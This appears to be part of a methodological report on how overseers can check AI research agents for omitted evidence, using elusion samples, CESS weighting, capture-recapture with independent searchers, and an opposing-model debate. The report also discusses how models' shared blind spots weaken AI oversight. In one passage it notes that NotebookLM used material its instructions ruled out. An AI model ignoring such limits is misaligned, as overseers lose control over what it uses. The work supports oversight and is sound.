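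In the legal review that Cormack and Grossman examined, the law firm Redgrave compared Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR, with the company's older machine-learning tool on 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant ones. Against the expert's judgements, aiR had a recall of 87.7%, compared with 64.4% for the older tool.

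Cormack and Grossman argue that this comparison was unfair. The older process counted a document as found only if a junior lawyer also accepted it, whereas aiR's choices counted without any human check. Under equal conditions, the older process had higher measured recall than aiR, both without a lawyer's agreement (97.2% against 88%) and with it (64% against 59.5%). Cormack and Grossman are not neutral, because they developed competing methods that also did well on this data, but they are right that both tools should be judged by the same rule. The recall figures are also imprecise because they rest on only 73 relevant documents. The 95% interval for aiR's 87.7% runs from 77.9% to 94.2%.

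aiR's agreement with the expert depended on which of its categories were counted as responsive. When only the documents it labelled responsive or highly responsive were counted, its overlap with the expert was 0.42, higher than the junior lawyers' 0.32. Reaching a recall of nearly 88% required also counting the documents it labelled marginal and those on which it returned an error, which reduced the overlap to 0.28.

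At that more generous setting, only 28.6% of the documents aiR accepted were relevant, which means it accepted about 17% of the irrelevant ones. With the same error rates on the archive's 10,000 unused documents, it would accept 22 of the 25 missing studies along with about 1,720 irrelevant documents. It might do better there, since most of the archive has nothing to do with blood pressure. Cormack and Grossman point to earlier tests in which only 0.3% to 1.5% of the documents were relevant, yet 67% to 88% of the documents the systems selected were relevant.

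Statisticians have developed a method called prediction-powered inference for combining a model's labels with a smaller number of human ones. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes the general form. Applied to missing documents, it becomes

missing documents ≈ A + N × d

where A is the number of unused documents that the model accepts, and d is the average difference between the human label and the model's label in a random sample (counting relevant as 1 and irrelevant as 0). If the model accepts too many documents, d is negative and corrects the total.

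The correction is right on average, but it is imprecise when the model makes far more mistakes than there are documents to find. At aiR's error rates, a sample of 300 would contain about 52 wrong acceptances, give or take six or seven. Each one changes the estimate by 33 documents, so the result could easily be off by 200 in either direction when the true number is 25. The 300 human labels alone would usually give an error of about 30. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) mentions a refinement, PPI++, that adjusts how much weight the model's labels receive, and in this case it should give them very little weight.

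*Counting Under Disagreement* also describes a way to work out the error rates of three or more models without human labels. The method works only if the models make mistakes independently, given the true label and the document's features. An overseer shouldn't assume this independence, because Mackenzie found that different models share a tendency to overrate.

It is safer to use the model to decide which documents people should read. The overseer can treat the documents the model accepts as the promising group in a weighted sample, have people judge a large share of them, and have people judge a smaller random sample of the rest. The estimate uses only human labels, so it stays unbiased even if the model is poor at spotting relevant documents, though some of the reading would be wasted. If the model is good, the overseer will quickly find most of the 25 missing studies. But to certify that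 a report is nearly complete, people would have to read a large sample of the documents the model rejected.

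## Correcting for the documents the system chose to read

An elusion sample estimates how many relevant studies an agent missed. An overseer may care more about which way the evidence as a whole points, and may hope to infer this from the documents the agent read.

A plain average of the documents an agent opened is unreliable. In the blood-pressure case, the 27 relevant studies the agent opened found an average fall of about 4.7 mmHg, but the average across all 50 relevant studies is 3 mmHg. When some groups answer polls less often than others, pollsters give extra weight to the people in those groups who do answer. Xiao and colleagues apply this idea to research agents in a method called Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), which gives extra weight to documents the agent was unlikely to open.

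### How early findings steer a search

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a search depends on its starting point. The study tested ten models on small collections of very short, fictional documents. In one experiment, the first page of results held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the wrong document first made nine of the models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Missing responses made the tenth model's result unclear. When the models received all the evidence in full, without searching, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The two conditions differ in more than the need to search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

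In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 43.5 points, mainly because its searches returned documents contradicting the suggestion much less often. Qwen3-Next's searches usually still returned them, but it opened them less often. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 opened them about as often as before and still gave more wrong answers. Three other Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, showed no detectable harm. Part of Luna's result may be mechanical, since a keyword search for the suggested name will return documents containing that name.

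Telling a model to look for contrary evidence did not reliably help. With that instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary documents more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened hardly any more contrary documents than before.

Agents searching the real web also depend heavily on their first steps. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies failed searches by the earliest mistake from which the agent could not recover. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, about 78% of failures began with the choice of what to explore. On GAIA, a broader set of tasks, only about 6% did. When the same agent ran five times on each BrowseComp question, the overlap between the runs' queries fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third, so one agent can read very different evidence on the same question.

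An agent may neglect evidence it finds late in a search. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which introduced DeepHalluBench, found that six research agents used less of what they retrieved as a search went on, even when the later results were more relevant. The agents also favoured repeated information. Among the most relevant groups of passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. An agent could therefore overlook a null result that appears in one paper and use a favourable result that appears in ten. These figures probably overstate the problem on ordinary questions, because the 100 test questions were deliberately difficult. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of them because two other agents had done badly on them, and made the other 25 by altering answerable questions so that they had no answer.

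*DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent accepted a conclusion too soon. When the public agent Open Deep Research ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, later evidence overturned 31.7% of the conclusions it had accepted along the way. The share rose to 46.4% when the agent started from the least plausible of five hypotheses.

### Weighting a document by its chance of selection

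CESS scores each document in the evidence pool from −1 to 1, with positive scores for documents that support the claim and negative scores for those that oppose it. The target is the average score across the whole pool, but the overseer learns the scores of only the documents the agent opened.

Suppose a pool holds four documents, with scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the target is 0. The agent opens one document. It has a 0.4 chance of choosing each supporting document and a 0.1 chance of choosing each opposing one. The expected score of the document it reads is

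0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6

The evidence is evenly balanced, but what the agent reads leans strongly towards the claim.

To correct for this, the overseer divides the score by N × p, where N is the number of documents in the pool and p is the chance that the agent would choose the one it opened. A supporting document then gives an estimate of 1/(4 × 0.4), or 0.625, and an opposing one gives −1/(4 × 0.1), or −2.5. The agent opens a supporting document 80% of the time, so the estimate averages

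0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0

This is the same weighting as in an elusion sample that favours promising documents, except that here the agent makes the selection.

The estimate is right on average but bad every time. It is never close to 0, and −2.5 isn't even a possible average score. CESS reduces the noise by having a model predict the score of every document before the search starts. The overseer begins with the average prediction, M, and uses the documents the agent read only to correct it. If y is a document's actual score and ŷ its predicted score, the estimate after one document is

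M + (y − ŷ) / (N × p)

Suppose the model predicts the right direction for all four documents but only half the strength, so its predictions are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The estimates are then half as far from the target.

| Document opened | Chance | Plain score | Weighted score | Weighted, with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either supporting document | 80% | +1 | +0.625 | +0.31 |
| Either opposing document | 20% | −1 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
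| Average over many runs | | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The average is correct even if the predictions are poor. A model that predicted +1 for every document would give an estimate of 1 after a supporting document and −4 after an opposing one, which still average 0. But the individual estimates would be even further from 0.

### Longer searches and early stopping

A real agent opens several documents and may stop at any point. If it tends to stop after finding support, the contrary documents it would have read later are missing from the average. CESS therefore also uses s, the chance that the search would get as far as a given round. The full formula is

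corrected estimate = M + (1/K) × sum of (y − ŷ) / (N × p × s)

where K is the maximum number of rounds and the sum covers the documents the agent read, one per round. If the agent had only a 25% chance of reaching the second round, the prediction error it finds there counts four times, to make up for the runs that would have stopped earlier.

Xiao and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average if the recorded probabilities are the ones the search used and every document has some chance of selection in every round. The second condition includes documents the agent has already read, so their setup allows the agent to select the same document twice.

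With only a few documents, the estimate is still noisy. CESS therefore moves it part of the way back towards the average prediction, a step known as shrinkage:

final estimate = M + λ × (corrected estimate − M)

It also cuts off any result outside the range from −1 to 1. The estimate keeps the whole correction when λ is 1 and uses nothing the agent read when λ is 0. Xiao and colleagues set λ without using the scores from the test questions.

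Shrinkage removes the guarantee, and the resulting bias can be serious. With the model that predicted +1 for every document and λ set to 0.5, the final estimate is 1 after a supporting document. After an opposing one it is −1.5, which CESS cuts off at −1. The estimates average 0.6, so they are exactly as biased as the agent's original reading.

### Where the improvement comes from

Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, with a total of 3,169 candidate studies. Two fairly small language models searched for four rounds on each question, with the studies in different orders. They also ran Open Deep Research 216 times on 36 debatable claims and made estimates from the first two documents it selected in each run. In the table, error is the average distance from the pool's true average score. Order effect is how much the estimate changes when opposing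 documents come first in the search results instead of supporting ones.

| Estimate | Error, medical reviews | Order effect, medical reviews | Error, public agent | Order effect, public agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

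With the public agent, error fell from 0.573 to 0.229. Predictions alone reached 0.240 without using anything the agent had read, so they account for about 97% of the improvement. On the medical reviews, the predictions were worse than the plain average, and CESS improved on that average by only 9%. Without shrinkage, the correction did slightly worse than no correction.

With the public agent, CESS's estimate also fell in the wrong category (positive, negative or neutral) 31% of the time, compared with 49% for the plain average and 33% for predictions alone.

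Any estimate becomes steadier as it moves towards a fixed prediction, so a smaller order effect isn't necessarily due to the probabilities. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared CESS with a simpler form of shrinkage at settings where both had the same error. CESS had a detectably smaller order effect in 10 of 28 comparisons, and the other 18 showed no clear difference. At settings where both had the same order effect, CESS had the lower error in three cases and the higher error in ten.

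In a longer test of up to ten rounds, a much simpler method was more accurate. It moved the plain average three-quarters of the way towards the typical answer on other questions. Its error was 0.243, compared with 0.310 for CESS, although its order effect was larger. Removing the selection probabilities from CESS left its error almost unchanged at 0.307 but raised its order effect from 0.161 to 0.435. The probabilities therefore seem to protect the estimate against a slanted ranking without making it much more accurate. That could still help an overseer who suspects that a search engine puts favourable studies first.

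The test pools were also much easier to work with than an archive. Each medical question had about 16 candidate studies, all selected by reviewers. The blood-pressure archive has 10,025 documents, of which 50 are relevant. Suppose the 25 cited studies score +1 each and the 25 missing studies score 0. The average is 0.5 across the relevant studies, but if irrelevant documents also score 0, it falls to 0.0025 across the archive. The overseer would have to identify the relevant studies before using CESS, and could then read all 50. The method makes more sense when a list of relevant studies already exists, as in a trial register, and each study takes an expert a long time to assess.

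### Documents the agent could never open

Weighting cannot correct for documents that had no chance of being selected. In the blood-pressure case, 18 of the missing studies did not appear in the results of any query. If the agent would never have searched for the supplement's chemical name, those studies had no chance of selection, and nothing the agent read shows what they found.

CESS then gives an interval instead of a single estimate. Let u be the share of the pool that the agent could not reach, and R the average score of the rest. The unreachable documents might all score −1 or all score +1, so the pool's average must lie between

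(1 − u) × R − u and (1 − u) × R + u

In this example, the pool is the 50 relevant studies, with the same scores as before. The agent could reach 32 of them, 25 with a score of +1 and seven with a score of 0, so R is 0.78. It could not reach the other 18, or 36% of the pool. The interval therefore runs from 0.14 to 0.86, which includes the true average of 0.5. Because the whole interval is above zero, the overseer can conclude that the evidence favours the supplement, but not how strongly. In practice the interval would be wider, because the overseer would have to estimate R from the studies the agent read.

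The interval is twice as wide as the unreachable share, so it quickly becomes useless as that share grows. In one simulation by Xiao and colleagues, the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The interval contained the right answer in all 16,000 cases, but it typically covered about 96% of the possible range. The overseer can narrow the interval by reading a random sample of the unreachable documents, or by justifying a tighter limit on the results those documents could contain.

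### Why correcting the estimate hides the skew

Suppose a second agent searches the same four documents with the opposite preference, selecting them with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The documents it reads will average −0.6, compared with 0.6 for the first agent. The full correction, before shrinkage, brings both estimates to 0 on average. This is correct, because both agents searched the same pool, but an overseer who compared the two corrected estimates would conclude that the agents searched in the same way.

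Xiao and colleagues prove that this applies to any estimate that is right on average no matter how the agent searches. The difference between two such estimates averages zero, so it can't measure how much the search policy changed what the agent read.

The overseer could instead subtract the corrected estimate from the plain average. For the first agent, this difference averages 0.6. But the difference from a single run is very imprecise, and it doesn't show whether the skew came from choosing documents or from stopping early. To separate those, someone has to rerun the search with one decision changed.

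Xiao and colleagues did this with paired interventions on 200 medical questions. They varied whether the agent chose the documents or the software chose them at random, and whether the agent decided when to stop or the search always ran for ten rounds. With two models and three repeats of each combination, this took 4,800 runs. The effect of letting the agent choose documents was moderately consistent across repeats, with a correlation of about 0.68, but the correlation for letting it decide when to stop was only about 0.10. A single search that stops at a convenient moment is therefore weak evidence that the agent tends to do so.

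Differences between CESS estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects of document choice (0.27 for one model and 0.24 for the other).

### Do deployed agents record the probabilities?

There is little sign that selection probabilities are being recorded. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* used agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' own interfaces. The study saved the queries, the sources returned and the sources cited, plus the pages the OpenAI agent opened, but no selection probabilities. The Anthropic agent wrote its reports from the search results without opening any pages, so CESS had no page-opening choices to correct. For commercial products, even the sequence of steps can be hard to get. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct it from the web pages that the products displayed, and Grok's pages didn't show its planning.

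Adding a field to the search log wouldn't solve this, because the probability of opening a document is hard to calculate. A language model can word the decision to open a document in a huge number of ways, and the chance of opening it is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) calls listing them all intractable and uses the probability of one standard wording instead. The problem is worse if the model always picks its most likely next word, because it will then open the same document every time it has the same history, leaving every other document with no chance of selection.

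An overseer could try to estimate the probabilities afterwards. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this for a deployed health coach by fitting a model to its logs. The fitted probabilities for the coach's choice of tool were off by about 0.16 on average. Even smaller errors can leave most of the original bias in place. In the four-document search, for example, if the overseer believed the probabilities were 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the weighted estimate would average 0.42 instead of 0.

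In a simulation, Xiao and colleagues did about as well with estimated probabilities (an error of 0.057) as with exact ones (0.058). But they kept only 5% of the correction, so mistakes in the probabilities could hardly affect the result.

The reliable solution is for software to choose documents partly at random and record the probability of each choice. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) can treat such probabilities as known because whoever designs the system sets them. Xiao and colleagues did much the same with Open Deep Research, replacing its search tool with one that drew documents at random from a fixed collection, with recorded probabilities never below about 1%. A company could build this into a product, but its agent would then sometimes read documents it would otherwise have skipped.

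In a large archive, this would satisfy the proof's conditions but wouldn't help much. Suppose the software followed the agent's choice 90% of the time and otherwise opened a random document from the archive. Every document would then have some chance of being opened at each step, but that chance could be as low as one in 100,000. Of the 28 documents the agent opened, about three would be random, and the chance that they included any of the 25 missing studies would be about 0.7%.

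## Repeating the search with a second, independent searcher

To check for evidence the agent never searched for, an overseer can give a second searcher (a person or another agent) the same question, pool and relevance rule, but not the first report or its queries. A searcher who has seen the report may reuse its search terms, and then both searches would miss the studies that use only the supplement's chemical name. The overseer should also word the question neutrally, asking what effect the supplement has on blood pressure rather than whether it lowers blood pressure.

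After both searches, the overseer applies the relevance rule to all the results, merges documents that describe the same trial, and compares the two lists. Any relevant study that appears only on the second list is missing from the report.

Blocking the second searcher's access to the first report is safer than telling it not to look, because it may not follow the instruction. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked AI tools to find articles that a published review had already collected. One tool, Google's NotebookLM, used the review's public dataset even though its instructions ruled this out, so the researchers did not score its search.

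### Estimating how much both searches missed

Suppose the first report uses 25 relevant studies, a second search finds 20, and 10 studies are on both lists, making 35 different studies in all. Capture-recapture uses the overlap to estimate how many relevant studies exist in total. Ecologists use the method to count animals by marking one catch, releasing it and checking how many animals in the next catch are marked. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases a disease register misses, and *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* uses it to study literature searching.

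The second search found 10 of the first report's 25 studies, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the relevant studies, its 20 studies imply a total of 50. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists and m for the number of studies on both,

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

So about 15 relevant studies are probably on neither list.

This formula tends to overestimate when the numbers are small, and it gives no answer if the lists share nothing. Chapman's correction fixes the second problem and reduces the first. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses it to estimate how many infections went unreported:

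total ≈ (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the blood-pressure case, this gives 48.6, with a standard error of about 7.5, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 35, the number already found, to about 63.

The overseer may not need the estimate. If the 10 new studies average 1 mmHg, like the missing studies as a whole, adding them lowers the report's conclusion by 1.14 mmHg. This exceeds the 1 mmHg margin, so the omission is material however many other studies exist. The estimate is most useful when the second search finds too little to show whether the omission is material and the overseer has to decide whether to keep looking.

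### Why the estimate is usually too low

Capture-recapture assumes that the second search is no more likely to find a study the first search found than one it missed. This is rarely true of literature searches, because any searcher is more likely to find a large, recent trial with the supplement's brand name in its title than a small trial in an obscure journal.

Suppose the two lists share 16 studies for this reason, instead of 10. The estimated total falls to 25 × 20 / 16, or about 31. The searches have found 29 studies between them, so only two seem to be missing, when 21 are. The estimate also looks more precise, because its standard error falls to about 2. The second search has added only four studies, which lower the conclusion by about 0.55 mmHg, so the overseer would accept the report.

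Shared preferences always push the estimate in this direction. Let N be the true total, a the average chance that the first search finds a relevant study, and b the average chance for the second. Let c be the covariance of the two chances across studies, which is positive when the studies that are easy for one searcher are also easy for the other. The expected overlap is N × (ab + c), so the estimate will be close to

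N / (1 + c / (ab))

Here a is 0.5, b is 0.4 and c is 0.12, which gives 50 / 1.6, or about 31. Any positive c makes the estimate smaller than N. This can happen even if the two searchers don't communicate or copy each other.

A second searcher that deliberately looks elsewhere causes the opposite error. If the overseer asked it to look for trials that found no effect, its 20 studies might include only five from the first list, and the formula would give a total of 100. Of the three searches, this one would find the most omitted studies, 15, but give the least accurate estimate of how many were omitted.

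### Tests against a known total

Some recent studies of AI tools publish enough counts to check the formula against a total that people had already established. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, put 20 medical questions to three chatbots. The questions came from new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for thorough systematic reviews, and those reviews included 442 studies. Over many runs, Claude Sonnet 5 cited 236 of the 442 and ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) cited 303. Both cited 212 of the same studies.

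Capture-recapture gives a total of about 337 studies from these counts. The two chatbots had cited 327 between them and missed 115, but an overseer using this estimate would conclude that they had missed only about 10.

Studies that no chatbot cited tended to be small, with a median of 97 participants, compared with 195 for those that at least one cited. Each doubling in size raised the odds of citation by about 50%, after adjusting for the study's age, citation rate and open-access status. Two agents that both favor larger studies would tend to miss the same small null trials. Some of the error may come from combining 20 questions, because a question that is easy for both chatbots also increases the overlap. The formula might be more accurate when applied to one question at a time.

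The same failure occurs when models judge documents instead of searching for them. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) used a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model to decide separately which papers to include in a review. Of the 38 papers that belonged in it, Qwen kept 34 and DeepSeek kept 33, and both rejected the same four. Because Qwen kept every paper that DeepSeek kept, the formula gives a total of 34, which suggests that nothing is missing.

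A capture-recapture estimate that is too low can still expose overconfidence if it exceeds the number of studies found so far. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) repeated the searches for four published reviews with Elicit, an AI research tool. The reviews had found 195 eligible publications. Elicit found 81, including 11 that the reviews had missed. Lau and Golder put the reviews' average recall at 94.5%, counting only publications that either search had found. But the reviews had found only 70 of Elicit's 81, or 86%. If they found the same share of all eligible publications, the total would be about 226, compared with the 206 known. The real total is probably higher if both searches tended to find the same kinds of publications.

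### Third searches and known documents

A third search can reveal that the first two missed the same studies, provided it works differently. Suppose the two agents find 29 studies between them, with 16 on both lists, which gives an estimate of two missing studies. A librarian who knows the supplement's chemical name then finds 20 relevant studies, eight of them new, so that estimate must be wrong. The overseer can treat the agents' 29 studies as one list and the librarian's 20 as the other. The lists have 12 studies in common, which gives an estimated total of about 48.

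Adding a third search with the same weakness as the others makes the estimate worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the third chatbot that Liu and colleagues tested, cited 119 of the Cochrane studies, only one of which the other two had missed. Comparing its list with their combined list gives an estimated total of about 330, even further from 442. Statisticians have models for three or more lists that allow for dependence between pairs of searches, but these still can't count studies that none of the searchers could have found.

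The overseer can also test the searches against a set of known documents. Before either search starts, the overseer collects some relevant studies from another source, such as a trial register or an expert, and doesn't tell the searchers about them. Suppose the overseer has 10 such studies and the two searchers together find six. At least four relevant studies are then missing, so an estimate of only two is too low. The result also suggests a combined recall of about 60%, though with only 10 known studies it could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. In a closed archive, the overseer could plant invented null trials, as long as someone removes them from the archive and the report afterwards.

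Systematic reviewers often run this test, but their method doesn't always measure recall. For *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, a team listed 30 important articles and retrieved 29, which it reported as 96.7% comprehensiveness. But the team had used the same list to improve its search terms, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the search finds other articles. An overseer should withhold the known documents until the searches are final.

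Well-known trials also make the test too easy. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* avoids relying on them by using every trial that 105 published reviews had included and that MEDLINE had indexed. Three standard search filters retrieved 98%, 94% and 91% of these 1,456 trials. Even the best filter missed 10 trials from a single review, a bad failure that its overall rate doesn't show.

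Known documents that a search misses can show what went wrong. *Are greenhouse gas fluxes lower from ley or perennial fallow* describes two, an article in Danish with only a short English abstract and a thesis that contained all the search terms but was not among Google Scholar's top 300 results.

The test also detects a second search that failed. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) had a language model write database searches for 81 published reviews. Average recall was 62%, but 18 of the searches retrieved none of the studies they should have. An overseer who used one of those as the second search would find nothing new, and might take this as evidence that the first report left nothing out. Breaking the task into a chain of prompts reduced complete failures to three.

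### How much of the evidence AI tools find

Two searches will probably miss much of the evidence if each finds only a small part of it, and recent measurements suggest that AI tools often find only a small part. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven deep research agents the topics of 72 surveys of language model research and counted how many of the surveys' papers the agents found. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* compared OpenAI's agent with two people on a question in dentistry.

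| Study | Tools | What they had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Kalbani and colleagues | Five AI tools | 102 articles that mention a weather pattern | 7% to 41% |
| Liu and colleagues | Three chatbots | 442 studies from 20 medical reviews | 17%, 37% and 63% per answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven deep research agents | 3,815 papers from 72 surveys | 3% to 21% |
| Lau and Golder | Elicit | Publications eligible for four reviews | 39.5% on average |
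| *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research* | ChatGPT Deep Research | 23 dental studies | 48% |

These figures aren't directly comparable. A survey's authors choose which papers to cite, so an agent that misses some may not have left out anything important. The chatbots were in ordinary chat mode, and some of the tools are now old. When Zhang and colleagues tried three current agents, the best recall was still only 25%, and the agents had raised recall mainly by listing more papers.

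Human searches are incomplete too. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* found that, in nine reviews of diagnostic tests, the reported searches of two major medical databases retrieved 85% of the publications the reviews included. *Modular literature review* reports that 29 extra searches, run to check the original work, found four records it had probably missed, one of which a reviewer had rejected by mistake.

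Running the same agent again often produces a very different list of sources. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The median overlap between two runs, measured as the number of shared sources divided by the number of different sources across both, was just over 0.01. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* found average overlaps of 0.44 for an OpenAI agent and 0.05 for an Anthropic one. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) tested deep research tools from three companies, and about 70% of the references changed between runs even with the most consistent tool.

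Liu and colleagues found much higher overlaps, from 0.56 for Gemini to 0.80 for ChatGPT, but they counted only studies in the Cochrane reviews. The low figures count every web page a report cites, and many pages repeat the same information. A typical report in Pykälä and Kaski's experiment cited 79 pages and shared about two with any other. Capture-recapture would put the total at around 3,000 pages. That might be a reasonable estimate of how many pages such a report could cite, but it doesn't measure how much important evidence is missing, so the overseer has to apply the relevance rule before using the formula.

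Low overlap also doesn't show that two runs are independent in the way the formula requires. An agent could pick different news articles on every run and still never search for the chemical name.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using a second model to find what repeated runs of the first one miss helps less than one might hope, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

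Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

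Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion from 130 models. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models with the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

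Similarity increased with capability, although they compared only models from different developers. They warn that as models improve, people may rely more on AI oversight while the models' blind spots become more alike.

Later work mostly agrees. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors in numerical estimates correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and 0.6 between answers from different models. Changing the model therefore helps, but the second answer is far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

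Adding more models does not remove every shared error. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 frontier models were all wrong on about 3% of questions. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 0.1% on one set of questions and 0.5% on another.

There are exceptions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while correlations within a group of other models averaged 0.90. Whether two models are independent evidently depends on the task. These studies also measured answers to questions, and two models that give the same wrong answer don't necessarily overlook the same documents. The Cochrane data is better evidence about searching, and it shows that Claude and ChatGPT missed many of the same studies.

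### Choosing the second searcher

The overseer should probably change what the second searcher can access before changing the model. Al Kalbani and colleagues ran two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with and without a university library login. The login raised Codex's total from 42 of the 102 articles to 82, and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. Before that, five tools built on three companies' models had together produced only 57 articles.

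Products with different names may search the same index. According to a presentation from the EPPI Centre, which specialises in methods for systematic reviews, Elicit, Undermind and Consensus all depend heavily on the Semantic Scholar database, so it is unclear how much independent retrieval a search of all three adds. Undermind estimates how complete its own searches are, according to *Eliot* (2026), but no such estimate can include studies that its index lacks. By contrast, Elicit was useful to Lau and Golder partly because its index differed from those the reviewers had used. In their fertility case, the four extra trials that Elicit found were in neither MEDLINE nor Embase, another large medical database.

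A different method of searching can help as much as a different index. *BibliZap* tested a tool that follows citations from one paper to another instead of matching keywords. In 66 reviews, a PubMed keyword search found an average of 75% of the included studies, with a median of 1,889 articles to screen. Adding the tool's top 500 results raised the average to 91% and the median to 2,388 articles. Adding all of its results raised them to 97% and 8,422. A citation search could work well for the blood-pressure report, because a trial that uses the chemical name may cite one that uses the brand name. But if the search starts from the report's own 25 studies, the two lists aren't independent, and the overseer shouldn't use their overlap to estimate a total.

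A human librarian is likely to differ most from the agent and may know the supplement's other names, but takes much longer. In the dental comparison, the two people spent 13 and 15 hours on the search, selection and validation, while ChatGPT took 19 minutes.

The easiest option is to run the same model again and ask it to look for contrary evidence. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, that instruction did not reliably improve either the search or the answer. Giving the model specific terms that the first search didn't use, such as the chemical name, may work better. Changing who appears to be asking probably won't change the results much, since Liu and colleagues found that lists for a patient, a clinician and a researcher overlapped more than lists from different chatbots.

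It's better to keep every relevant study that any searcher finds than to keep only those that several agree on. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* suggests treating papers that recur across runs and models as a "high confidence set", but this would be a mistake in a completeness check because it discards the studies that are hardest to find. Voting can also lose correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Nobody can tell which model to believe on an exam question without already knowing the answer, but an overseer can check a study that only one searcher found by reading it and applying the relevance rule.

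## Giving an opposing model the same sources

An opposing model reads the research agent's report and then looks for evidence against it, unlike an independent second searcher, which never sees the report. The opposing model has the same sources as the research agent and earns a reward for showing that the report is wrong or one-sided. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between the two without having read all the sources.

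An opposing model can search directly for the omissions that would do the most damage. For example, a random sample would probably miss a notice retracting one of the cited trials, but an opposing model could search for "retraction" together with the name of each trial, which would take 25 queries. However, if the opposing model finds nothing, the overseer can't calculate how much might still be missing, which would be possible if a random sample had found nothing.

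### How the exchange works

The overseer first finalizes the report, the pool, the relevance rule and the margin for a material omission, so that neither model can change them to suit its case. The opposing model then receives the report, the search log and the sources. How much it can find depends on which sources "the same sources" includes. The table assumes an average of 1 mmHg across the missing studies that the opposing model can access.

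| Sources the opposing model receives | Missing studies it could find | Average after adding them all | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 28 documents the agent opened | 2 | 4.7 mmHg | no |
| All 45 documents the agent's searches returned | 7 | 4.1 mmHg | no |
| The whole archive, with the agent's search tool | 25 | 3.0 mmHg | yes |

Equal access therefore has to cover everything the agent could have read, not just what it did read.

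For each objection, the opposing model names a document that the report doesn't use, quotes the relevant passage and explains what it changes. Software checks that the document is in the pool, that the report doesn't cite it, and that the quotation matches the text word for word. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work finding that model-written critiques help people find flaws but sometimes invent them. The software checks remove the crudest inventions before the judge sees them.

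The agent can then concede an objection, dispute it with quotations of its own, or bring in other unused documents that support its conclusion. The judge reads the disputed passages and decides which objections meet the relevance rule. Software adds the accepted studies to the average and compares the change with the margin.

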